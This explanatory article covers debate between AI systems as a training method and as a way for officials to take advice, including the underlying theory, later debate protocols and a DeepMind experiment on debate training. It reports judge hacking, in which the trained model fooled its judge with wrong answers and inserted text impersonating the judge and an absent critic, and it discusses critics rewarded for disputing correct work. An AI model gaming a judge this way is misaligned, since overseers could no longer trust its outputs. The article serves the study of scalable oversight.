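# Debate between AI systems as a training method and as a way of taking advice

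## Two uses of a debate between AI systems

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, who decides which has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems for tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Debate can also be a way of taking advice. For example, a minister or committee can read a debate about a policy between two already trained systems before making a decision.

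The two uses can produce identical transcripts, but the verdict has different effects. In training, an algorithm uses the verdict to adjust the debaters so that they argue in the winning manner more often. When an official stages a debate to get advice, the debate may change the official's mind, but it leaves both systems unchanged.

### The format

In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads all of this and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximise its chance of winning. The paper suggests this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

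"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. The paper concedes that this rule would be odd for people, who learn from each other as they talk. It suits debaters already trained to the point where they open with their best answer.

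Suppose a legislative committee has to decide whether a flood barrier is worth its cost of 400 million. A cost-benefit analysis puts the benefits at 500 million, but it contains one error that nobody on the committee has noticed. It counts 150 million in avoided repair bills twice, once as a saving to householders and again as a saving to the insurers who would have paid those bills. The true benefits are 350 million, so on these figures the barrier is not worth building.

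The committee asks two AI advisers whether the barrier is worth its cost. One says it is, and the other says it isn't. The adviser against the barrier points to the two lines in the table. The adviser for it replies that the lines cover different losses, and its opponent then quotes definitions from an appendix showing that they cover the same ones. The members could not have audited the whole analysis, but they can compare two definitions. The debate could still fail, because the adviser against the barrier might miss the error and argue about construction delays, or the adviser for it might talk the committee out of a correct objection.

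### How a verdict becomes training

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In debate training, the reward comes from the judge's verdict.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that used debate to train an experimental model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In this asymmetric form of debate, a debater called Alice writes a solution and a critic called Bob argues against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is r, the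 share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this makes no difference to how either side should play. Training changes the debaters' weights but not the judge's.

Alice and Bob are the same model given two different prompts. Researchers call this self-play, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, used it to become superhuman at Go. Self-play is appealing because the opponent improves along with the player. As the model gets better at finding flaws as Bob, it has to make arguments as Alice that withstand the stronger criticism.

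Self-play is meant to reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. If one adviser in the flood-barrier debate always defended the double-counted benefits and the other always let them pass, the second adviser could win more often by pointing out the double count, provided the committee could recognise it once shown. Those strategies would therefore not be an equilibrium. Whether the debaters are honest at equilibrium depends on several conditions. The main one is what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

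To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge and nobody replies. For the committee, this would mean hearing only the adviser that favours the barrier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with this kind of one-sided self-defence on code and logic problems. Its debates are inference-only, meaning that the models are prompted to argue and are not trained on the result. The value of debate for training is outside the paper's scope, so its findings bear most directly on what a judge can learn from reading a debate.

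Some training methods that use the word "debate" work on a different principle. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) aims to train a model that does better when several models discuss a problem together. The reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no judge to persuade, and the method needs questions with known answers. The committee has no answer key for its barrier, and the 2018 paper proposed a judge for this kind of situation.

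### Four cases

Someone asking a model a question can choose whether to run a debate, regardless of whether the model was trained through debate.

| | The user gets an answer only | The user reads a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate-trained model | The 2018 proposal in its basic form | A staged debate between models that training has rewarded for winning |
| General-purpose model | The ordinary query to one chatbot | A staged debate between models that argue because a prompt tells them to |

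The 2018 proposal belongs in the upper left because it uses debate in training but doesn't require it afterward. Irving and colleagues write that "At test time it suffices to stop after step 2", the step at which the debaters state their answers. A committee that asked a debate-trained adviser about the barrier would therefore receive an answer and might never see an argument. The debates would have taken place earlier, over other questions and before other judges, and would affect the answer only through the adviser's weights. The paper applies the same reasoning to systems that act in the world, such as robots. Training needs one debate per action, but in use the system can stop once it has computed the actions. The paper also allows for the upper right, noting in a parenthesis that agents could simulate debates at the time of use to strengthen their answers.

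The paper explains this emphasis at the start. It calls alignment a training-time problem because the behaviour and incentives of an unaligned agent are difficult to fix after training. Many people in AI safety know the idea of getting AIs to debate but haven't realised that the original proposal is about training.

A short prompt is enough to stage a debate between general-purpose models, meaning finished models that nobody has rewarded for winning debates. The debaters' prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) fits on half a page. It assigns each model one of two opposing statements, specifies three rounds, a judge and a word limit, and forbids conceding. It also tells them to "Remember that winning the game is the primary objective".

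This differs from the 2018 format in two ways that matter for the committee. First, debaters in the 2018 game choose their own answers, so one that expects to lose with a false answer can choose a true one. Here the prompt assigns the sides, so when the two statements contradict each other, one model has to defend the wrong one. One of the advisers would have to keep defending the double-counted benefits however obvious the error became. Second, an instruction to win replaces the reward for winning. The instruction lasts for one conversation and relies on habits the model learned in other training, whereas a reward repeated over many debates changes those habits.

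An official in 2026 probably has access only to the use in the lower row of the table. Kenton and colleagues trained an experimental model, and the concurrent work by Wells and colleagues that they describe started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, also for research. No developer appears to have reported using debate to train a model it released to the public. Developers publish only partial accounts of their training, so one of them could have done this without saying so, but it isn't safe to assume that a commercial chatbot has had this training.

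### What officials do now

Most of the documented advice that officials take from AI belongs in the lower left of the table, where one person asks one chatbot. Tavares's *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (2025) recounts that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said he uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told an interviewer that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. His ministry said in reply to a freedom of information request that he had used no chatbots in his official capacity. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) cites public records in which a staff member in Everett, Washington, gave ChatGPT a draft ordinance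 on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider.

Hidden errors like the one in the flood barrier example also occur in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* summarises an investigation by the publication Transformer into the city of Kingsland. ChatGPT wrote the city's ordinance on water backflow from a one-sentence prompt, and the council approved the ordinance and a resolution on fees almost verbatim. The city's water superintendent had read the ordinance before the vote. When reporters later asked him about it, he did not recognise one of the fees, and he said that another, an annual charge of $25 per device, should have been a one-time charge. This kind of error is easy to understand once someone points it out, but a human reviewer had missed it.

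Pointing out an error is sometimes the hardest part, though. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* reports that an AI tool gave a member of the European Parliament wrong legal advice, and that legal experts needed two days to demonstrate the error.

Larger government systems mostly sort and summarise. The British tool Consult grouped more than 50,000 submissions on water reform into themes in about two hours, followed by 22 hours of expert checks, according to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents work by the researchers Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who compared four ways of analysing policy documents, from expert reading to a fully scripted pipeline. None of the four has models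 argue with one another.

A second model can point out things the first one misses. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave several chatbots the same analytical checklist for an American rule on AI exports. ChatGPT and Claude picked out the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audit mechanisms, while Grok still treated it as primarily an export-control document. A committee that had asked only Grok would not have known that other models emphasised those provisions. But disagreement can also come from the wording of a prompt. In small-scale tests, AlgorithmWatch changed the politician named in a prompt from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat, and in one case the answer about which position the evidence "most strongly supports" reversed, though this did not happen every time. Two advisers may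 therefore disagree about a flood barrier solely because of how someone phrased the request.

There seems to be no documented case of officials staging a debate between rival models. The nearest precedent is a hearing in April 2021, when the Committee for the Future, a standing committee of the Finnish parliament, questioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, through two "personalities" called Muskie and Saara. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), members asked about poverty, unemployment and education, and the committee wanted to learn whether AI could supply arguments and counterarguments as human experts do. That aim was close to the aim of a staged debate, but both characters ran on one model and answered the members' questions instead of each other's arguments. Some official may well have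 staged a debate in private since then, but chat histories rarely become public. AlgorithmWatch notes that the British government released seven of one minister's prompts and then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

Commercial products already put the same question to several models, mostly without having them argue. Model Council, a mode of the research assistant in Microsoft's Copilot, sends the same query to a GPT model and a Claude model. Microsoft says the output is two full reports and a summary of where they agree and differ. *Microsoft Adds Multi-Model AI to Copilot Researcher* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in a companion mode, Critique, one model drafts and another reviews. This is closer to the solver and critic in the DeepMind experiment. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models vote, read one another's arguments and may change their votes. Conceding is welcome in this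 discussion, but under the 2018 rules each change of mind would count as a defeat.

*Beyond Replay* uses language models to simulate debates in the UK Parliament as an aid to decisions, with a question on ultra-processed food as an example. One of its models, GovernmentGPT, was trained on Hansard, the official transcripts of Parliament, so it learned to sound like a parliamentary debate but was not rewarded for winning one. *LLM-judged policy debates* instead proposes that two people argue over a policy claim and a language model give the verdict. In September 2026, a journalist put Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on one live panel, where they answered each other by name (Shalev, 2026, *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS*). A committee could hold a similar debate about its flood barrier with two AI subscriptions and a prompt.

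## What the theory promises and on what conditions

With two subscriptions and a prompt, the committee could reproduce the format of the 2018 proposal, but not its reasons for trusting the winner. Those reasons depend on how well the debaters play, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on training to produce good play. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two aims in supervising very capable AI. One is a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and the other is a mechanism that catches a finished model when it says something false. A staged debate can only serve the second aim, but researchers developed most of the theory of debate with training in mind.

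### The central claim

The intuition behind the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues built a small website to try this out. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see, and each player may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest player says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar now needs another story. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they left a formal experiment to others.

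"AI safety via debate" lists three further hopes that depend on its central claim being true. The first is that at every equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play, or a similar method, can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. The third is that the resulting debaters are about as capable as AI trained with no safety measures, since developers might otherwise skip debate. None of these follows from the central claim alone. For example, debaters might never learn to refute lies, even if doing so is easy in principle.

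### What the PSPACE theorem covers

The paper's theorem concerns how much a debate can widen the range of questions a judge can decide. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that reads a debate and outputs yes or no. The program must run in polynomial time, which means its running time may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, but may not double with every added symbol.

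If an AI system can give the program a piece of evidence, the program can settle not only the questions it could work out alone but also those whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. Adding an opponent lets it settle still more questions. Alice now wins only if she has a statement x such that the program decides in her favor whatever reply y Bob makes. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where H is the judge and q is the question. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀).

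Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, then for any problem in the class PSPACE there is a quick judge with whom optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit.

The proof takes a few lines, since a textbook theorem already describes PSPACE in terms of such chains. But the result depends on optimal play. An optimal debater finds the winning statement whenever one exists, which can mean searching a tree of possible arguments too large for anyone to write down. The judge sees only one path through that tree. Similarly, a novice can learn something about the opening move of a Go game by counting the final score, but only if both players were strong. The theorem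 assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and "AI safety via debate" calls these results "analogies only".

### Counting the primes up to 16

The paper illustrates the theorem by counting prime numbers, and a small case shows where the guarantee comes from. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but Alice claims there are seven. She must split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to her total. Bob names the half whose count he says is false. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they go on until a single number is left for the judge to check.

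| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins. The judge has done four additions and one check without counting the primes. Wherever Alice had put the extra prime, one of her counts would have been false. If she had given the correct total, six, Bob would have had no false half to name.

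Now suppose Bob names 1–8 in the first round. Alice's count of four is correct there, so she can tell the truth for the rest of the debate. If Bob continues to 5–8, then 7–8, then 7, the judge confirms that 7 is prime and Alice wins. The false claim that there are seven primes up to 16 stands, although the judge made no mistake and both sides kept to the rules. It also stands if Bob concedes at the start, or if he gets three rounds right and then names 16 instead of 15.

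So the debate format guarantees a correct result only if Bob plays well. If he picks halves at random, he has a one in 16 chance of reaching the false number. For the primes up to about a million, the debate takes 20 rounds and his chance is about one in a million. To do better, he has to know the true counts, which the debate spares the judge from working out. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With 200 digits that is about 2^100 steps, far beyond any computer, while the judge still has only 200 additions and one check to do. The theorem covers this case because it assumes Bob has as much computing power as the task requires.

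The paper's one experiment approximates optimal play by search. A judge program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels got 59.4% of them right. An honest debater and a liar then each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. That is practical in a game of six moves, but a debate in ordinary language has far too many possible replies for such a thorough search.

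### The conditions

Bob's skill is only one of the things that the argument takes for granted.

| Condition | Why the argument needs it | Can a staged debate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum reward | Bob gains by exposing Alice's error | It can announce a winner, but only training turns the verdict into a reward |
| Near-optimal play | Bob finds the false half | No, the 2018 proposal relies on training for this |
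| Free choice of side | Nobody has to defend a falsehood | Yes, if the organiser lets the models choose their answers |
| A judge who is reliable on small claims | The last check comes out right | Yes, if the official or an expert can make that check |
| Arguments that break down into small claims | The dispute can reach something checkable | For some questions, and training can't change which |

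Irving and colleagues advise against softening the zero-sum rule by rewarding both debaters when both are honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base such a reward, and two debaters with a shared reward could settle on statements that sound consistent but are both false. In a staged debate, Bob has no reward, only an instruction in the prompt to win.

Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters close to the optimum will still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe a possible cycle in training, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training gets close enough to optimal play. *An alignment safety case sketch based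 on debate*, a research agenda connected with the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "exploration guarantees" (roughly, assurances that training tries the strategies that matter) among the things debate needs besides the game itself.

The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Self-play helps because both sides use the same weights. In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a reader asked whether a company could have two potential suppliers debate. Another reader answered that suppliers have private information, so each can make claims about its own product that the other can't refute. Christiano added that among people a smoother talker might beat an honest one, whereas one model playing both sides would "hopefully" have equal abilities. He did not think this was a large advantage, because a model can be better at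 arguing one side of a question than the other. A committee that has one company's model debate another's lacks even this advantage.

Free choice of side is easier to arrange. If honesty is the winning strategy, most debates between well-trained debaters would open with agreement. A staged debate can allow this, but the committee may then have no arguments to read. Organisers can avoid that risk by assigning the sides, but then one model may have to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues assign sides in their own experiments because they want to see whether the honest side wins, and they, unlike the committee, know which side is honest.

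The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference that a person with basic mathematics can check without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and are not sure themselves that people can do it reliably. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that the judge will accept. In training, a developer can take majority votes, give more weight to better judges and set aside questions that people judge badly. These remedies are harder for the committee to use, because it has only one question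 and its own members have to judge it.

Prime counts split neatly because the halves don't overlap. In the flood barrier case, each of the two lines for avoided repair bills may be accurate on its own, and the error lies in adding them together. If the rules let Bob dispute only a single line, he loses. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the 2018 format with human debaters and judges and found that every claim in an argument can be true while the overall implication is misleading. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims support, so that Bob can dispute the inference itself. Questions that require weighing many considerations are harder still, since a debate follows one line of argument. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob attack the summary, but Irving and colleagues are confident in this approach only when the considerations combine in a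 way as simple as addition.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

A liar can exploit the fact that a real Bob, unlike the Bob in the theorem, has limited computing power. Suppose the debate is about whether a very large number, the product of two primes, is itself prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that it isn't. Alice claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims separately that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify it he would have to factor the number, and the security of RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. Alice can't identify the false claim either, but she can make her argument without knowing which it is.

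Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They doubt the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, because a judge can see that factoring is the harder problem. But they were worried that they could apparently construct such arguments for every physics question in their human debates. An honest argument with many steps looks much the same to the judge, because in both cases one debater says the argument is sound and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify themselves.

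### Three repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument. Bob reads it and picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a flaw because reading the argument takes him about as much effort as writing it took Alice. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with little more computation than solving the task requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a developer could train a model to draft contracts while showing human raters only a fixed number of sentences from each one.

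The protocol also covers questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She has to estimate the share of people who would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if her estimate is close enough to their actual rate of agreement. This works with a constant amount of human judgement only if small shifts in people's judgements produce proportionately small shifts in the conclusion.

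These results assume that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a written argument exists which people could check given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the second assumption may be too strong, because the human-checkable argument can be too long for the AI to produce even when the AI's own computation is short. In the 2023 paper, unlike the 2018 one, debates continue after training, while the model is in use. These debates have no human judge, and the user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection.

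*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting claims step by step but gives Bob an easier job. He estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to name the false part, and Alice chooses which part to pursue. In every round, the scoring compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with what his new estimates for its parts imply. Alice earns a reward proportional to the gap if she predicted its direction. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimate.

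Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of the unfactorable number into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find the factor, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she splits that range into ten again, his error shrinks to about a hundredth. Bob has meanwhile put the probability that the number is prime close to zero, and Alice has no way to show that he is mistaken, so he wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

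However, this protocol also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments by spreading doubt over all their parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every part herself and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts make only a small difference to the whole. A conclusion supported by two-thirds of the relevant studies is fairly stable, but a long proof in which every line has to be right is unstable, so the protocol may reject it even if both debaters know it is correct.

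The theorem guarantees that, against a dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low and needs only moderately more computation than she does. The bound on his computation grows exponentially with the number of parts into which Alice splits a claim each round, so she may use only a few. The proof constructs this Bob through a series of corrections, each of which requires knowing the true answers, and the authors note that nobody could run the procedure. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

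This guarantee is weaker than the one in 2018. Bob's strategy is a response to one particular Alice, an arrangement game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the result holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. A developer can at least monitor whether training has worked by looking at Alice's average reward over many debates, but an official who stages a single debate has no average to look at. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability wrongly. Three of the revised paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the revision is dated July 2026. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, Barnes praised the formal work in a comment but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because correct but unstable arguments still lose.

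Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, restored the stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In their version, Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has at least about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by picking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob is unlikely to find it with a random pick. He can then win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

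Li and colleagues express this sensitivity as a number ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority. For an argument that needs all q of its parts to be true, ρ equals q. If Alice lies and Bob picks parts with the right probabilities, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of staying on a false claim in each round, and at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of doing so for all d rounds. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in each debate, and 300 repetitions would catch it about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³ claims, almost a million.

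Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning that on every individual question it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect such equilibria to be much easier to reach in training than Stackelberg equilibria, though they report no training runs. Alice must still be able to answer every part and find an argument that is not too sensitive. Bob only has to understand how the parts support the whole. An ordinary program with a random number generator could play his role, so this is the only one of the three protocols in which protection against a lying Alice does not depend on training her opponent. To use it, the committee would need an agreed rule for how the parts settle the claim, hundreds of repetitions and a judge who gets the final check right every time, which would make the process closer to an audit by spot checks than a debate between two advisers.

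Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only ask for human judgements needs on the order of ρ^d of them on these problems, so no such protocol can do substantially better. The new protocol doesn't help with counting primes by halves, because one wrong half makes the total wrong, so ρ is 2 in every round. A debate about the primes up to a million would need about a million repetitions, and with that many the judge could check every number.

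## What debate training does to a model

Several teams have rewarded language models for winning debates and measured what the models learned. The fullest evidence comes from the Google DeepMind experiment on competition mathematics, in which one model plays both Alice and Bob.

### One training step

For each problem in a training batch, the training program picks either Alice's solution or Bob's critique to work on. If it picks Alice's solution, the model writes several solutions to the problem, then switches to Bob's prompt and writes a critique of each one. In both roles, it first reasons in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge can read. The judge then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and casts its eight votes.

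Suppose four solutions receive eight, six, two and zero votes. Alice's rewards are then 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to turn rewards into changes in the weights. Wells and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment at about the same time, used the common method of subtracting the group's average from each reward. This gives the four solutions scores of +0.5, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to write solutions like the first two and less likely to write solutions like the last two.

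When the program picks Bob's turn, it keeps one solution fixed and has the model write several critiques of it. Suppose the solution keeps all eight votes against one critique, six against another and one against a third. Bob's reward is the fraction of votes the solution loses, so the critiques earn 0, 0.25 and 0.875, and the update favours the third. About half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob, and both halves change the same weights.

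This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether Alice's answer is right. If her solution is correct and the third critique is a bluff that confused the judge, the update makes the model more likely to bluff. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key for every problem, but in the debate runs they used it only to measure the effects of training. They kept it out of the rewards because the tasks where debate is most needed have no answer key.

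### Judge hacking

To find out what Bob contributes, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice alone. The judge read her solution without any critique and voted by the same method. On its own, this judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model that was better at math than it was.

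Alice's accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge voted for her more and more often. This is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A wrong solution that fools the judge gets the same reward as a correct one, so once the model happens to find a way to fool the judge, training reinforces it.

The experimenters followed this by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Simple percentage agreement can mislead here, because a judge that accepts everything looks good whenever most answers are right. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the verdicts match the key perfectly and 0 when they have no relation to it:

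MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 60 of those 70 answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.52. Later in training, the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. Alice now wins on 93 problems instead of 70, although she solves no more of them correctly, and the MCC has dropped to 0.25. In the actual run without Bob, the judge's MCC also fell steadily as Alice's reward rose.

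One of the paper's examples comes from late in that run. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, one at a time over the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and Alice had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. She noticed that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible piles, and answered 128. She had assumed that letter 9 always comes next, but the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. A pile with k of the first seven letters left therefore allows k + 2 orders, and the correct total is 704. Alice repeatedly declared her logic sound, and even included remarks by an imaginary Bob who could find no flaws. The judge went through her steps, repeated her assumption and accepted the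 answer.

About 90% of Alice's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the absent critic by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems, and found that learning to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, finds a related failure when a model trains on its own verdicts about answers, without reference answers.

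### What Bob adds

The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer when Bob, the critic, took part. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues used the answer key as the reward. Adding Bob therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key, or about 45%.

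That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with the answer key. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, and the figure without a critic pools three. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

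Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its best level as training continued, whereas without him it declined. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two-player game stable, so some of the delay in judge hacking may be due to slower learning rather than Bob's criticism.

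In one example from a run with a 100-word limit on critiques, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. She worked out a lower bound for part of the expression and calculated her answer from it. Bob objected that no three positive numbers reach that bound, because the equation they would have to satisfy at the bound has only one real root. The judge correctly ruled against Alice. This resembles what was hoped for in the 2018 proposal, except that the judge went back through much of the algebra itself instead of just checking Bob's point. It did so because its instructions were to rule on the final answer, which can be right even when the argument for it is flawed.

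Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles of forgetting and relearning that Irving and colleagues had feared, by pitting versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. Alice kept improving for roughly the first 40% of the run and Bob for roughly the first 25%, with no clear cycles after that. The two had apparently settled into stable play, though this doesn't show that they had reached the theory's honest equilibrium.

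Competition without criticism did not have the same effect. Hacking set in faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions from Alice, with no arguments about either, than when it judged solutions one at a time.

### Why Bob needs a word limit

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They became much longer, the judge tended to believe long critiques, and Bob soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues say in a post about the experiment that accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that if Alice loses whatever she writes, her good and bad solutions all earn about the same reward, so she stops learning from the updates.

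The main experiment therefore limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Alice's solutions had no word limit. Limiting the critiques kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Bob also has a built-in advantage because he writes after reading Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any objection he might make.

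Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some way. A word limit is one such restriction, but it also limits honest criticism. A critic could explain the double-counted repair bills in the flood-barrier analysis in 50 words, but might need more to explain an error that depends on how five tables fit together. In that case, the limit would keep the critic from showing that the analysis is bad.

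### When the prompt and the reward disagree

Bob's default prompt in the DeepMind experiment called him an "Honest Broker". It told him that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm Alice's solution if it was correct. But his reward gave him an incentive to dispute correct solutions. If the judge would otherwise accept a correct solution by eight votes to none, Bob received no reward for confirming it, but he received 0.125 for a quibble that changed one vote.

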